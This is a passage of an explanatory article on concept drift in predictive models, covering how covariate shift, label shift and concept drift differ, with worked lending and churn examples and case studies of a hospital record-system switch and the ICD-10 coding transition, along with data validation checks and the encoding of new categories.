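# Concept drift: why models stop fitting the world, how the change is detected, and when to retrain

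## What is concept drift, and what other changes in data is it confused with?

Concept drift is a change over time in the relationship between a predictive model's inputs and the outcome it predicts. A bank's model may have learned from ten years of loans which applicants tend to default, and a mail filter may have learned from old messages what spam looks like. If borrowers or spammers later behave differently, the model keeps applying the old pattern and its predictions get worse, although nothing in the software has broken.

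Most such models come from supervised learning. A developer collects past examples, each pairing inputs, called features, with an outcome, or label. An algorithm fits a rule linking the two, and the developer applies it to new cases whose outcome is still unknown. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a chemical plant, where the features are the sensor readings at 2 p.m. on January 2 and the outcome is the quality of the product made at that moment. The method works only if the new cases resemble the old ones in the respects that matter.

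Probability gives "resemble" an exact meaning. Write X for the features and Y for the outcome. The joint distribution P(X,Y) is the probability of every possible combination of the two, and it splits into factors in two ways:

P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) P(X) = P(X|Y) P(Y)

The joint distribution of features X and outcome Y can be factored as P(X)P(Y|X) or as P(Y)P(X|Y). In the first, P(X) describes which cases turn up, and P(Y|X) is the probability of each outcome for a case with given features. A supervised model estimates P(Y|X). In the second, P(Y) is how common each outcome is overall, and P(X|Y) describes the features of cases with a given outcome.

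Each of the three standard kinds of change alters one factor. In covariate shift ("covariate" is a statistical term for an input), P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. In label shift, P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X), so the same inputs now go with different outcomes.

### A worked example

To compare the kinds of change, suppose a lender has two equally large groups of borrowers, A and B. The default rate is 2% in group A and 10% in group B, so it is 6% overall. The lender's model has learned these rates exactly.

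| | Share of B | Default rate in A | Default rate in B | Overall default rate | Old model's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 2% | 10% | 6% | 6% |
| Covariate shift | 80% | 2% | 10% | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| Concept drift | 50% | 2% | 20% | 11% | 6% |
| Label shift | 52% | 4.2% | 19.2% | 12% | 6.2% |

The overall default rate rises in all three cases, so a manager who watches only that number can't tell them apart. After the covariate shift, the lender loses more money, but the model's predictions for each borrower remain correct, and it forecasts the new total. After the concept drift, it underestimates defaults by almost half.

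Covariate shift is harmless here only because the model had learned P(Y|X) perfectly for both groups. Real models learn it much better in some regions of their data than in others. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) describes a car detector trained only on pictures from sunny days. Snow doesn't change what a car is, so P(Y|X) is unchanged, but the detector may still fail in snow because it had no data from which to learn that part of P(Y|X).

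The label-shift row starts with 1,000 borrowers, of whom 60 default (10 from group A and 50 from group B) and 940 repay (490 from A and 450 from B). The number of defaulters then doubles to 120, while the mix of groups within each outcome stays the same. That gives 20 defaulters from A and 100 from B, and the 880 who repay include about 459 from A and 421 from B. Group A's default rate rises from 2% to 4.2% (20 out of 479), and group B's rises from 10% to 19.2% (100 out of 521). Changing only the overall default rate has therefore changed P(Y|X) as well.

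However, the odds of default rose by the same factor, about 2.1, in both groups, so B is still riskier than A and ranking borrowers by risk gives the same order. Decisions based on a fixed cutoff may still change. A lender that refuses anyone with more than a 15% chance of default should have accepted group B before the shift and should refuse it afterward.

This explains an apparent disagreement in the literature. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) groups a change in class balance with the changes that leave the decision boundary valid. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) works through a case in which two equally common classes become 80% and 20% of the data, and the best boundary between them moves. The ranking stays valid, but the place to cut it depends on how common each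 outcome is.

Label shift also changes the usual measures of a model's quality. Suppose a classifier flags 70% of the borrowers who will default and 10% of those who will repay. If 6% of borrowers default, about 31% of its flags are correct. If 12% default, about 49% are correct, although the classifier and its flagging rates for each group are unchanged. Accuracy also depends on the class balance, and *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* points out that a drift detector that monitors the error rate can raise an alarm when only that balance has changed.

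Whether a change is covariate shift or concept drift also depends on which features the lender recorded. The growth of B to 80% of borrowers counts as covariate shift because the lender recorded each applicant's group. Without that record, all applicants would look alike, and the same change would appear as a rise in their default rate from 6% to 8.4%, which is concept drift.

Barboza and colleagues give a medical example. Severely ill patients are more likely to get a treatment and less likely to recover. If the mix of mild and severe cases changes and no one has recorded severity, the statistical link between treatment and recovery changes too, even though the treatment works as it did before at each level of severity. A model that adapts to the new link is adapting to the new mix of patients, but its developers may wrongly conclude that the treatment itself has changed.

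### One term, several meanings

The phrase "concept drift" is older than the notation. Schlimmer and Granger (1986), in *Incremental Learning from Noisy Data*, used "concept" for a rule that sorts cases into categories, such as the combination of air pressure, wind and humidity that means rain. They gave the examples of a fox that must revise its idea of prey as a rabbit's coat changes with the seasons, and signs of rain that stop working after a volcanic eruption. They also described a problem the field has worked on ever since, which is how to tell whether a failed prediction is noise or a sign that the concept has begun to drift.

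In *Beyond incremental processing* (1986), the same two researchers tested a learning program called STAGGER on a concept whose definition they switched twice. The last definition was "blue or green." Performance dropped right after each switch because the old definition no longer fit, but the program then learned the new one each time.

*Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts* (Widmer and Kubat, 1994), a technical report that preceded their 1996 journal article of the same name, traces drift to a hidden context, something that affects the outcome but that the learner can't see. For example, the meaning of "mild weather" depends on whether the speaker is in Siberia or Central Africa, and Beatles fans and Depeche Mode fans had different ideas of a fashionable haircut. For the lender without a group field, the hidden context is the group.

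Later researchers defined concept drift in terms of probabilities, but they used the term in different ways. In *Characterizing Concept Drift*, Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015) define a concept as the whole joint distribution P(X,Y), so any change in it is concept drift. They avoided the older definition of a concept as a fixed rule from features to outcome because such a rule can't describe two borrowers with identical records, one of whom repays while the other defaults. All three changes in the table are concept drift under their definition. They call a change in P(Y|X) "class drift" and a change in P(X) "covariate drift," and add "pure" when the other distribution doesn't change.

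Gama and colleagues also start from the joint distribution, but they call a change in P(Y|X) "real" concept drift and a change in P(X) "virtual" drift. They note that "virtual" has had several meanings: some researchers used it for drift that leaves the target concept unchanged, and at least one used it for drift that moves the decision boundary. Others use "concept drift" only for the narrowest case. For example, *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a paper on software that estimates what students know, defines it as a change in P(Y|X) while P(X) remains the same.

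Moreno-Torres and colleagues tried to standardize the terms. They proposed "dataset shift" for any difference between the joint distributions of training and later data, and "concept shift" for the narrower case of a change in the relationship between X and Y. Among earlier definitions, they found one paper that used "covariate shift" for a change in P(Y|X), the opposite of its usual meaning. They called the inconsistency "a disservice to the field." It persisted after their proposal, and in *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments*, Cabrera Martin, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) still found research scattered across subfields with different vocabularies.

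The dispute over terms also reflects a disagreement about causation. Moreno-Torres and colleagues held that covariate shift can occur only where the features cause the outcome, as a cardholder's behavior determines whether there is fraud, and that label shift can occur only where the outcome causes the features, as a disease produces symptoms. Webb and colleagues replied that real problems usually mix the two directions, and that most learning algorithms use only the correlations.

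Webb and colleagues also objected to the requirement that P(X|Y) stay fixed. If two equally common products each have a 10% defect rate and the rate for one is halved, that product's share of all defects falls from a half to a third. P(X|Y) has changed, so the case doesn't meet the definition of label shift. Webb and colleagues thought it an obvious case of drift in the classes, and it is, but it fits what Moreno-Torres and colleagues called concept shift, because P(Y|X) changed and P(X) didn't. On this point the two groups disagree more about the name than about the facts. The objection about causes is stronger, because a lender's file typically contains some causes of default, some effects of money trouble and much that is neither.

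From here on, "drift" means any change in P(X,Y), and "concept drift" means a change in P(Y|X), whether or not P(X) changes too. This reserves "concept drift" for changes that make a model wrong even where it used to be exactly right. Under this definition the categories overlap, since label shift ordinarily involves some concept drift, as the borrower example showed.

### The shape of a change in time

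A rise in group B's default rate from 10% to 20% can pose quite different problems for a lender, depending on how it happens. In sudden drift, the change comes all at once, as when a plant replaces a sensor with one that has a different calibration, an example from Gama and colleagues. In incremental drift, a small change occurs at every step, as when a sensor slowly wears out.

In gradual drift, as *CaDrift* (2026) and most surveys use the term, the old and new patterns coexist for a while. For example, a reader of property news who has bought a house turns to articles about holiday homes but still goes back to the old interest for a time. In recurring drift, a past pattern returns, either on a schedule, as with the seasons, or irregularly, as with fashion.

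Researchers have disputed whether gradual and incremental drift are different, and the borrower example shows why. Under gradual drift, each new borrower in group B comes from either the old regime, with a 10% chance of default, or the new one, with a 20% chance. When half come from each, the group's default rate is 15%. Under incremental drift, the rate rises steadily from 10% to 20% and also passes through 15%, so monthly default rates alone can't distinguish the two.

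Webb and colleagues settled the matter by definition. They call the mixing process "probabilistic drift," and require of incremental drift only that the distribution move steadily away from the old concept and toward the new one. A given change can satisfy both definitions, or just one. (To add to the confusion, they use "gradual" for any drift in which no short interval contains a large change.)

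Webb and colleagues call a very short-lived change blip drift. For example, an online store's figures on Cyber Monday, the day of discounts on the Monday after Thanksgiving, differ sharply from those for the rest of the year, but the old pattern returns on Tuesday. A blip differs from an outlier, which is a single odd record. A system that adapts to a blip may do worse afterward if it fails to switch back. Webb and colleagues also observed that the usual terms for types of drift depend on stable periods before and after each change. If the data never settle, it is hard to say where one sudden drift ends and the next begins.

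That is one reason they proposed to measure drift as well as name it. Their measures use a distance D(t,u) between the distributions at times t and u. A drift that starts at t and ends at u has magnitude D(t,u) and duration u − t. Its path length is the sum of the distances covered in short steps from t to u, in the limit as the steps shrink. Its rate is the speed of change at a given moment, and the average rate over a period is path length divided by duration.

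If group B's default rate climbs steadily from 10% to 20% over a year, and distance is measured in percentage points, the magnitude of the drift is 10 points, the path length is also 10 points, and the average rate of drift is 0.8 points a month. If the default rate instead climbs to 18%, falls to 12% and then rises to 20%, the magnitude and duration are the same, but the path length is 8 + 6 + 8 = 22 points and the average rate of drift is 1.8 points a month. A lender that compared only January with December would see the 10-point rise but miss the swings in between.

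Webb and colleagues left the choice of distance open, and in their own experiments used the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. For two lists of probabilities p and q it is

H(p,q) = (1/√2) · √( Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)² )

Cabrera Martin and colleagues list the same distance and measures, so these remain in use. But a large drift isn't necessarily damaging. For the joint distributions in the borrower table, the Hellinger distance from the starting point is about 0.23 for the covariate shift, 0.07 for the concept drift and 0.08 for the label shift. The covariate shift is by far the largest change, yet it left the model's forecast correct. Webb and colleagues suggest also applying the measures to P(X), P(Y) and the conditional distributions, and this example is a good reason to do so.

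The measures also don't capture how much of the data a change affects, which Webb and colleagues call its scope. When group B's default rate doubles, the half of the model that covers the other group is still right. A new kind of credit card fraud also changes the probability of fraud for only some transactions, leaving the older schemes as they were.

### Where the changes come from

A cause of drift is distinct from a kind of drift, and one event can produce several kinds at once. For models of people and businesses, most causes fall into three groups.

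An organization or a government may change a business rule or the meaning of a field. When tax law changes, for example, different taxpayers count as compliant. New categories may also appear. If a web page gets an extra button, users can make a choice that no past user made. People's behavior also changes as social and economic conditions change.

Some of these changes happen in the world, and others only in how someone records it. Taylor and Nakhaeizadeh, in *Learning in Dynamically Changing Domains*, describe an example of each from industrial projects of the early 1990s. At Daimler-Benz, a system for diagnosing faults in automatic transmissions reached the accuracy its developers wanted, but its rules later became completely invalid because the parameters of the diagnosis device had changed. In the other project, which used data on customers with mobile telephone cards, the customers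 changed how they paid, and models that assumed fixed behavior couldn't account for the change.

The three families don't match this division exactly. A new merchant code in a payments file may stand for a new kind of shop, or for an old kind that is now listed separately. Inflation, another of Taylor and Nakhaeizadeh's examples, is an event in the world, but it acts much like a change of units because a rule containing a fixed sum of money goes out of date as the money loses value.

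The difference matters most when choosing a repair. If an age field switches from years to months, dividing the new values by twelve restores the old relationship, and all the old records remain useful. But if borrowers respond to a recession in a way they never have before, converting the old records won't help, and the lender has to wait for new ones.

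## What happens when a field changes its meaning or a business rule changes?

An age field that switches from years to months is a simple case of a general mechanism. A model never receives a customer or a patient, only a record, and some rule produced that record. Write z for the real state of a case, such as everything a customer has bought and when, and g for the recording rule, so that the model's input is x = g(z). What the model learns about x is an average over all the real states that the rule records as x:

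P(Y|X=x) = Σ P(Y|Z=z) P(Z=z|X=x), summed over every z for which g(z) = x

P(Y|Z) describes how people behave, and the rule g doesn't affect it. But g determines which people share the same x. If someone changes g, each value of x covers a different set of people, so P(Y|X) changes, which is concept drift even though people behave as they did before.

### A new definition of "inactive"

Suppose a store with 10,000 customers wants to predict who will leave. Its data include a flag that marks a customer as inactive after 90 days without a purchase. The marketing department then shortens the period to 30 days.

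| Last purchase | Customers | Share who leave | Number who leave | Old flag | New flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 6,000 | 5% | 300 | Active | Active |
| 31 to 90 days ago | 2,000 | 20% | 400 | Active | Inactive |
| Earlier | 2,000 | 60% | 1,200 | Inactive | Inactive |

Under the old rule, 60% of inactive customers and 8.75% of active ones (700 out of 8,000) leave. Under the new rule, 40% of inactive customers (1,600 out of 4,000) and 5% of active ones leave. Both rates have fallen, yet the same 1,900 people leave. The customers in the middle row are more likely to leave than the other active customers but less likely than the other inactive ones, so moving them from active to inactive lowers both rates.

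A model trained on the old flag still assigns a 60% risk of leaving to customers flagged inactive and 8.75% to everyone else. It now forecasts 2,925 departures, about 54% too many. If the store sends a discount to every customer flagged inactive, it sends twice as many as before, and the extra 2,000 go to people with a 20% chance of leaving.

If the store kept the purchase dates, it can repair the damage by recomputing the flag under either rule for any past month. The flag alone isn't enough. Unlike a change of units, the old rule can't be reversed, because it gave the same value to the 6,000 recent buyers and the 2,000 less recent ones.

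### Kinds of change

An unnoticed change of units can badly damage a model's predictions. If a model has learned that customers over 65 behave differently, and the age field switches from years to months, the model treats everyone older than five years and five months as over 65.

Default values cause trouble because they look like real data. Say an application form used to leave income blank when the applicant skipped the question, and a new version fills in 0. The model has learned to associate zero income with, perhaps, students or people out of work, and now treats applicants who just didn't answer the same way. Some models can't accept blanks, so engineers commonly fill them in. They have to choose the filler carefully to avoid changing predictions unexpectedly, as *deequ data quality validation for machine learning pipelines*, a paper on Amazon's library for testing data, points out.

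Income bands, age groups and labels such as "high-value customer" all depend on cutoffs, like the 90 days in the store's flag. Moving a cutoff puts some people in a different group.

An organization can also redefine the outcome. If a lender starts counting a loan as in default when a payment is 60 days late instead of 90, the recorded default rate rises even though borrowers pay as before. The inputs look the same, but the old model's forecasts are now too low. The old labels are also wrong for retraining, but the lender can correct them if it kept the payment dates.

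Unlike all of these, a real change of policy affects what happens in the world. Suppose the lender starts to let borrowers who lose their jobs skip two payments. Some who would have defaulted now repay, so P(Y|Z) itself has changed and converting the old records won't help. One policy can also change both behavior and records. If the lender starts to ask for payslips, some risky applicants will go elsewhere, and a recorded income of $50,000, which applicants used to report themselves and sometimes overstate, now comes from a document.

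Replacing an upstream system, or a vendor's model that supplies a feature, can bring several of these changes at once. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt et al., 2015), a paper by Google engineers, calls an input unstable if its behavior changes over time. This can happen when the input comes from another model that keeps updating, or when a different team owns it and can change it at any time.

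Even an improvement to such an input can make the model's predictions worse. If a signal was miscalibrated, the model probably learned to compensate, and it will keep compensating after the signal is corrected without notice. For example, a vendor's fraud score might be 10% for transactions whose real risk is 20%, and a model trained on those scores would learn to double them. When the vendor corrects the score to 20%, the model's output jumps to 40%.

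Sculley and colleagues also describe a company that introduces new product numbers but keeps the old ones in the data to ease the transition. The model still relies on the old numbers for some products when, a year later, someone deletes the code that fills them in.

### A hospital replaces its record system

Something similar happened at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Its intensive-care records from 2001 to 2012 make up MIMIC-III, a widely used public dataset. The public version hides the real dates, so researchers had usually tested models on patients from all years shuffled together. For *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019) obtained the year of each admission, so they could train models on earlier patients and test them on later ones.

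The study used 21,877 intensive care stays, each the patient's first and at least 36 hours long. The features were 7 demographic items and 181 laboratory results and vital signs from the first 24 hours. The models predicted whether the patient would die in intensive care (7.4% did) and whether the stay would exceed three days (47.1% did).

In 2008 the hospital switched its record system from CareVue to MetaVision. Heart rate changed from item 211 to item 220045, and the other measurements got new codes too. None of the old raw codes appear in the later records, so for a model trained on those codes, all of these measurements would be missing.

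Nestor and colleagues compared four ways of presenting the measurements to a model:

- the raw codes
- a statistical compression of them into 68 numbers (principal component analysis)
- an automatic grouping that matched the codes' descriptions to a medical dictionary
- 68 groups that experts defined by hand, such as a single heart-rate feature combining items 211 and 220045, with all values converted to common units

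They also compared a model trained once, on 2001–2002 data, with one retrained every year on the previous year only and one retrained every year on the full history. The table gives the results for predicting deaths with full-history retraining. "Largest loss" is the biggest fall in AUROC from the first test year to any later year.

| Model | Largest loss, raw codes | Largest loss, expert groups | Average AUROC, raw codes | Average AUROC, expert groups |
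|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| LSTM (neural network for sequences) | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| GRU-D (neural network that allows for missing values) | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

The random forest lost 0.29 even though it was refit every year on all the data so far. Just after the switch, nearly all of that data still used the old codes. Most models trained on raw codes were slow to recover, and only GRU-D began to improve after about two years of new records.

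*Rethinking clinical prediction* (Nestor, McDermott and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the study, compared the training regimes using only random forests. On raw codes, the model trained once got worse after the switch, and the performance of the one trained only on the previous year dropped suddenly during it. Only the model that combined expert groups with the full history performed as expected throughout. Even so, a forest trained once on 2001–2002 data with expert groups predicted deaths in 2012 reasonably well for a model that old, with an AUROC of 0.74.

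The automatic methods did less well. Compression scored below the raw codes and also failed to carry over from year to year. Dictionary matching helped logistic regression and GRU-D somewhat, but the performance of the random forest and the LSTM didn't recover.

Part of the advantage of expert groups is unrelated to the switch. When Nestor and colleagues shuffled the years together, so that every model trained on both sets of codes, grouping still raised logistic regression's AUROC for predicting deaths from 0.71 to 0.85. Combining codes leaves fewer gaps in the data, which probably helps in any year. The columns of losses are therefore better evidence of robustness than the averages.

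The damage also depended on the task. When predicting long stays, the random forest's largest drop was 0.10 on raw codes and 0.03 on expert groups, while GRU-D dropped only 0.01 on raw codes. These results come from one hospital, where experts had to build the mapping by hand, and another hospital would need its own mapping.

Researchers who test only on shuffled data could overlook the problem. With raw codes, the random forest scored 0.82 on shuffled data but averaged 0.76 when it predicted later years from earlier ones.

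### A country replaces its diagnosis codes

On October 1, 2015, the United States replaced its ICD-9-CM diagnosis codes with a far more detailed system, ICD-10-CM. The number of allowable codes rose from 14,567 in 2015 to 71,486 in 2017. Many of the new codes subdivided old ones, but the new system also combined and rearranged codes, so only about 5% of the old codes had a one-to-one equivalent.

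Ellis, Hsu and colleagues (2020) measured the effect on recorded disease rates in *Diagnostic Category Prevalence in 3 Classification Systems*. They used insurance claims from 2010 to 2017, covering more than 18 million privately insured people under 65 each month. The changeover was almost immediate, with 99.8% of diagnoses in the new codes by October 2015. The insured people's ages, sexes and plans barely changed that month, so a sudden jump in a disease's recorded rate almost certainly came from the change in codes.

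Analysts usually sort the tens of thousands of codes into broader categories, and Ellis and colleagues compared three classifications that do this. In the one that the Department of Health and Human Services uses to redistribute money among health insurers, the recorded rate of heart attacks rose by 131.5%. Diabetes with chronic complications rose by 92.4%, and completed pregnancies with complications fell by 54.5%.

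Heart attacks showed no meaningful change in the same claims under a classification from another federal agency, the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. The two classifications had differed on one type of heart attack, known as non-STEMI after its appearance on an electrocardiogram. The health department's classification started to count it as a heart attack in 2015, while the other agency's already did. The jump in diabetes had a similar origin. Doctors used to record diabetes and low blood sugar under separate codes, which didn't necessarily count as a complication. A single new code covers both, and the classification counts it as a complication.

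These are some of the largest jumps among hundreds of categories. About 16% of the categories in each of the two detailed classifications rose or fell abruptly by 20% or more, but none of the World Health Organization's 19 broad chapters did. Other researchers found smaller effects. In *A narrative review of the impact of the transition to ICD-10*, Kusnoor, Blasingame and colleagues (2019) describe a study of hospital patients on Medicare, public insurance mainly for older Americans, in which the sudden changes ranged from −8.9% for irregular heartbeat to +10.9% for psychoses. In a sample of a million veterans, diagnoses of 34 chronic conditions were largely consistent across the switch, with exceptions such as Alzheimer's disease.

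Some of the change was gradual. Doctors seldom used some of the new codes in 2015 and 2016 but started using them more in 2017, which contributed to a steady rise in recorded complicated diabetes. A rule that changes overnight can still produce incremental drift if people take years to adopt it.

Lee, Yin and Zhang (2023), in *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records*, trained a neural network to predict heart failure and stroke in patients with coronary artery disease, using data up to the end of 2013. They then scored it month by month, and its AUROC declined gradually before dropping rapidly from October to December 2015.

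That drop came even though Lee and colleagues had converted every old code with the official conversion tables and kept only the first three characters of each, which removes most of the new detail. The conversion probably fell short because the mapping between old and new codes is ambiguous. In Medicaid billing data from Illinois, according to a study that Kusnoor and colleagues cite, 36% of the mappings from old codes to new were convoluted. The switch may also have changed the outcome along with the inputs, because the same records determined which patients counted as having heart failure or stroke.

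Models built on the new ICD-10 codes perform about as well as models built on the older ICD-9-CM codes. *An administrative data merging solution for dealing with missing data* reports AUROCs of 0.788 for a mortality model built on ICD-10 data and 0.784 for one built on ICD-9-CM. In *ICD-10 coding algorithms for defining comorbidities of acute myocardial infarction*, models of death after a heart attack scored between 0.81 and 0.83 in either system. The trouble comes when a model trained on one system is used on the other.

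### Checks on incoming data

Engineers can catch such changes in several ways before they reach a model. *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) argues that input errors can cancel any gain from a better algorithm, so the data deserve as much care as the algorithm.

The basic tool is a schema, which lists the fields a program expects, each field's type (whole number, text, date), the values it may take and whether it may be blank. *Not Your Usual Type(s)* (2026) gives the example of a passenger-class field whose values change from the number 1 to the word "First." A schema check catches this change immediately. The paper describes such avoidable mismatches as a recurring cause of failure across millions of production jobs.

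Programs can run such checks at several points. The system in *Building a Correct-by-Design Lakehouse* (2026) confirms, before any data move, that each step of a pipeline supplies the columns and types the next step needs. While the job runs, it compares the actual data with the schema before saving any results. *Shift schema drift left* (2026) moves part of the checking earlier, to when a developer builds the program, but still checks the live data because a source can always send data that doesn't match what it declared.

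Range tests also check that values fall within set limits. Engineers often write them as unit tests, the small automatic checks they use for code. The test "age lies between 18 and 100" catches the switch to months, since an adult's age in months is at least 216.

Monitoring tracks the statistics of each field instead of single values. *Drifter* (Škrlj, Ki-Tov and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool from the online advertising company Outbrain that watches each feature's coverage (how often it has a value) and cardinality (how many different values it takes). In one case, a feature vanished for a while and came back. Its usefulness score returned to normal but fluctuated more than before, so the researchers inferred that the process generating the feature had also changed. Formal statistical tests can make comparisons of these statistics more sensitive.

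Versioning a field's definition directly addresses a change in its meaning. Sculley and colleagues recommend keeping a frozen copy of an unstable input and using it until someone has vetted the update. But the frozen copy can go stale, and maintaining several versions costs money. A cheaper measure is to store with each record the version of the rule that produced it, so that "inactive, version 1" and "inactive, version 2" stay distinct.

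A data contract is an agreement between the team that supplies data and the team that uses it. *Formalizing ETLT and ELTL Design Patterns and Proposing Enhanced Variants* (2025) defines it as the structural, semantic and quality rules that incoming data must satisfy, and proposes that no data should be able to bypass it. In the paper's motivating case, a negative figure for energy consumption reached financial dashboards unchecked and delayed regulatory filings by weeks.

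It is unclear how widely teams use these methods. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven focus groups with 37 practitioners from banking, technology and e-commerce. Participants mentioned tracking the model's predictions in six sessions and statistics on each feature, such as the share of blanks, in five. Table schemas and rules such as an age range each came up in only two. Teams may have checks that nobody mentioned, but the pattern suggests that they monitor the model's inputs and outputs more than they write down what the fields mean.

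### What the checks miss

The table applies three kinds of check to the examples above and to two new ones. In the weight example, the range test accepts values from 30 to 250. In the second-to-last row, the store's rule changes to a different one that happens to flag the same number of customers.

| Change | Type check | Range test | Monitoring of blanks, averages and shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 becomes "First" | Caught | Caught | Caught |
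| Age in years becomes months | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Weight in kilograms becomes pounds | Missed | Mostly missed | Caught |
| Blank income becomes 0 | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| "Inactive" changes from 90 to 30 days | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| "Default" changes from 90 to 60 days late | Missed | Missed | Caught only when outcomes arrive |
| "Inactive" gets a new rule that flags equally many people | Missed | Missed | Missed |
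| Borrowers may skip two payments | Missed | Missed | Caught only when outcomes arrive |

If a weight field changes from kilograms to pounds, a person who weighs 70 kilograms is recorded as 154, which is still a plausible weight in kilograms. A range check with an upper limit of 250 would flag only people over about 113 kilograms, and an engineer might mistake those few alarms for typing errors.

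A field's meaning can change without a visible change in any column. Suppose the store redefines "inactive" as 60 days without a visit to its website. The new rule still flags 2,000 customers, but only 1,000 of them are long-absent customers. The other 1,000 are recent buyers who shop in person. If these people leave at the usual rates for their groups, the share of inactive customers who leave falls from 60% to 32.5%, and the share of active customers who leave rises from 8.75% to 15.6%.

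The field's type and range are unchanged, and so is the share of inactive customers. The old model still forecasts the correct total of 1,900 departures, but its forecasts for both groups are badly wrong. Only comparing forecasts with outcomes separately for each group will reveal the error, and this can't be done until the outcomes are known.

*Shift schema drift left* acknowledges this limit, describing its own checks as structural rather than semantic. Data contracts are supposed to cover semantics as well, and a contract can state that "inactive" means 90 days without a purchase. But to verify this, a program needs the purchase dates so that it can recompute the flag and compare. If it receives only the flag, the contract works only if the people who change the rule remember to announce it.

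Recent studies of production failures suggest that the quiet cases are common, though none counts changes of meaning separately. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) classified 150 incidents in systems that combine language models with search and other tools. Breaking changes in a tool's schema accounted for 5.3% of them, and type errors between components accounted for another 5.3%. A schema check could catch many of these. *Agentic Self-Healing for Data and AI Pipelines* (2026) lists a change in how a source system fills a field among the usual causes of pipeline failure, and says the symptom usually appears several steps downstream of the cause.

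*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) found that 53% of the public AI incidents it verified were silent. Standard software monitoring measures whether a system responds, how fast it responds, and how often it returns errors. A system can pass all three checks while giving wrong answers.

*From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025) works through an invented but realistic example. A company's model that predicts which customers will leave triggers 22% more retention offers in a week. The true outcomes arrive a month late, so nobody can tell yet whether the model is wrong. The cause is a new version of the software that logs activity in the company's app, which records less activity than the old version did. Customers are as active as ever, and every logged value is within the allowed values.

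The surest way to separate a change of rule from a change in the world is to apply the old and new rules to the same cases. American statisticians did this when the country adopted ICD-10 for causes of death in 1999, years before adopting it for diagnoses. Kusnoor and colleagues recount that researchers used 1.85 million deaths from 1996, 80% of that year's total, to estimate the effect of the new codes. The top five causes stayed the same, but Alzheimer's disease entered the top ten in eighth place and chronic liver disease dropped out. Since the deaths were the same, the new ranking could only have come from the coding. A store can do the same with its flag by computing both versions for a month before it retires the old one.

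## What happens when new categories appear?

In early 2020, hospitals were treating a disease that had no diagnosis code. That February, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention told them to record pneumonia caused by COVID-19 with two existing ICD-10-CM codes, J12.89 for other viral pneumonia and B97.29 for other coronaviruses. COVID-19 got its own code, U07.1, on April 1, and the pneumonia it causes got a separate one, J12.82, on January 1, 2021.

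Each change caused a different problem for models that use diagnosis codes. In February, B97.29 acquired a new meaning, but no new value appeared in the data. On April 1, a value appeared that no training record contained. The following January, one group of patients previously coded as J12.89 got a separate code.

Whether the code is an input or an outcome also matters. U07.1 is an input to a model that predicts deaths from diagnoses, and an outcome for a model that predicts diagnoses from symptoms. Webb and colleagues define the appearance of a new class as P(Y=y) rising from zero. *A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification* (2025) calls this concept evolution. For a new input value, P(X=x) rises from zero in the same way. This doesn't make anything the model learned about other values false, but its training data had no examples of the new one.

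If a bank labels each fraud scheme separately, a new scheme is a new class and needs its own label. If the bank's only labels are "fraud" and "legitimate," a new scheme changes the existing fraud class.

### Splits, mergers and retired codes

When an organization rearranges its categories, it can often keep the old model and just convert between the old and new categories. Which changes are easy to convert depends on whether they affect a feature or the outcome.

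| Change | In a feature | In the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| One value splits in two | Convert both new values back to the old one | Forecasts hold for the pair, but separating them takes new labels |
| Two values merge | Recode the old records and refit | Add the two old probabilities |
| A value is retired | Find out which value its cases now get | Move its probability to the label that replaced it |

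Suppose two diagnosis codes merge, one with 300 patients of whom 10% died and one with 100 patients of whom 30% died. The hospital can calculate from old records that the merged code has 60 deaths among 400 patients, or 15%. If the codes are outcomes that the model predicts, the hospital can just add their predicted probabilities. A 20% chance of one diagnosis and a 15% chance of the other become a 35% chance of the merged diagnosis, assuming that each patient gets only one of the two.

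Splitting an outcome is harder because the old label doesn't show which new category a case belongs to, though another field sometimes does. For most of 2020, hospitals recorded COVID-19 pneumonia as J12.89 together with U07.1, so an analyst can relabel those records with the newer code, J12.82. These conversions work only if the old and new groups correspond cleanly, and many did not in the switch from ICD-9 to ICD-10.

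### How encodings handle an unseen input

Most models work with numbers, so a program first has to encode each category as numbers. The encoding largely determines what happens to a category that wasn't in the training data.

Suppose a payments company predicts fraud from merchant codes alone. Groceries make up 50% of its transactions and have a fraud rate of 0.5%. Travel makes up 30%, with a rate of 1%, and electronics 19%, with a rate of 3%. Rare codes make up the remaining 1%, with a rate of 6%. The overall rate is about 1.2%. A new code then appears for shops whose real fraud rate is 5%.

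| Encoding | How the model treats the new code | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot, with groceries as the reference | As groceries | 0.5% |
| Shared "other" value | As a rare code | 6% |
| Hashing, if it collides with electronics | As electronics | 3% |
| Target encoding | As an average code | 1.2% |
| Learned embedding with a new row | As a random set of numbers | Arbitrary |

One-hot encoding gives each known code a column, which contains 1 if the transaction has that code and 0 otherwise. The new code has no column, so a transaction with that code has 0 in every column. *vtreat* (Zumel and Mount, 2016), a paper on a data-preparation package, interprets this as assuming that the new value has no effect. But many programs drop one column as redundant and use that category as the reference. If that category is groceries, the model treats the new code as groceries, and its forecast is a tenth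 of the true rate.

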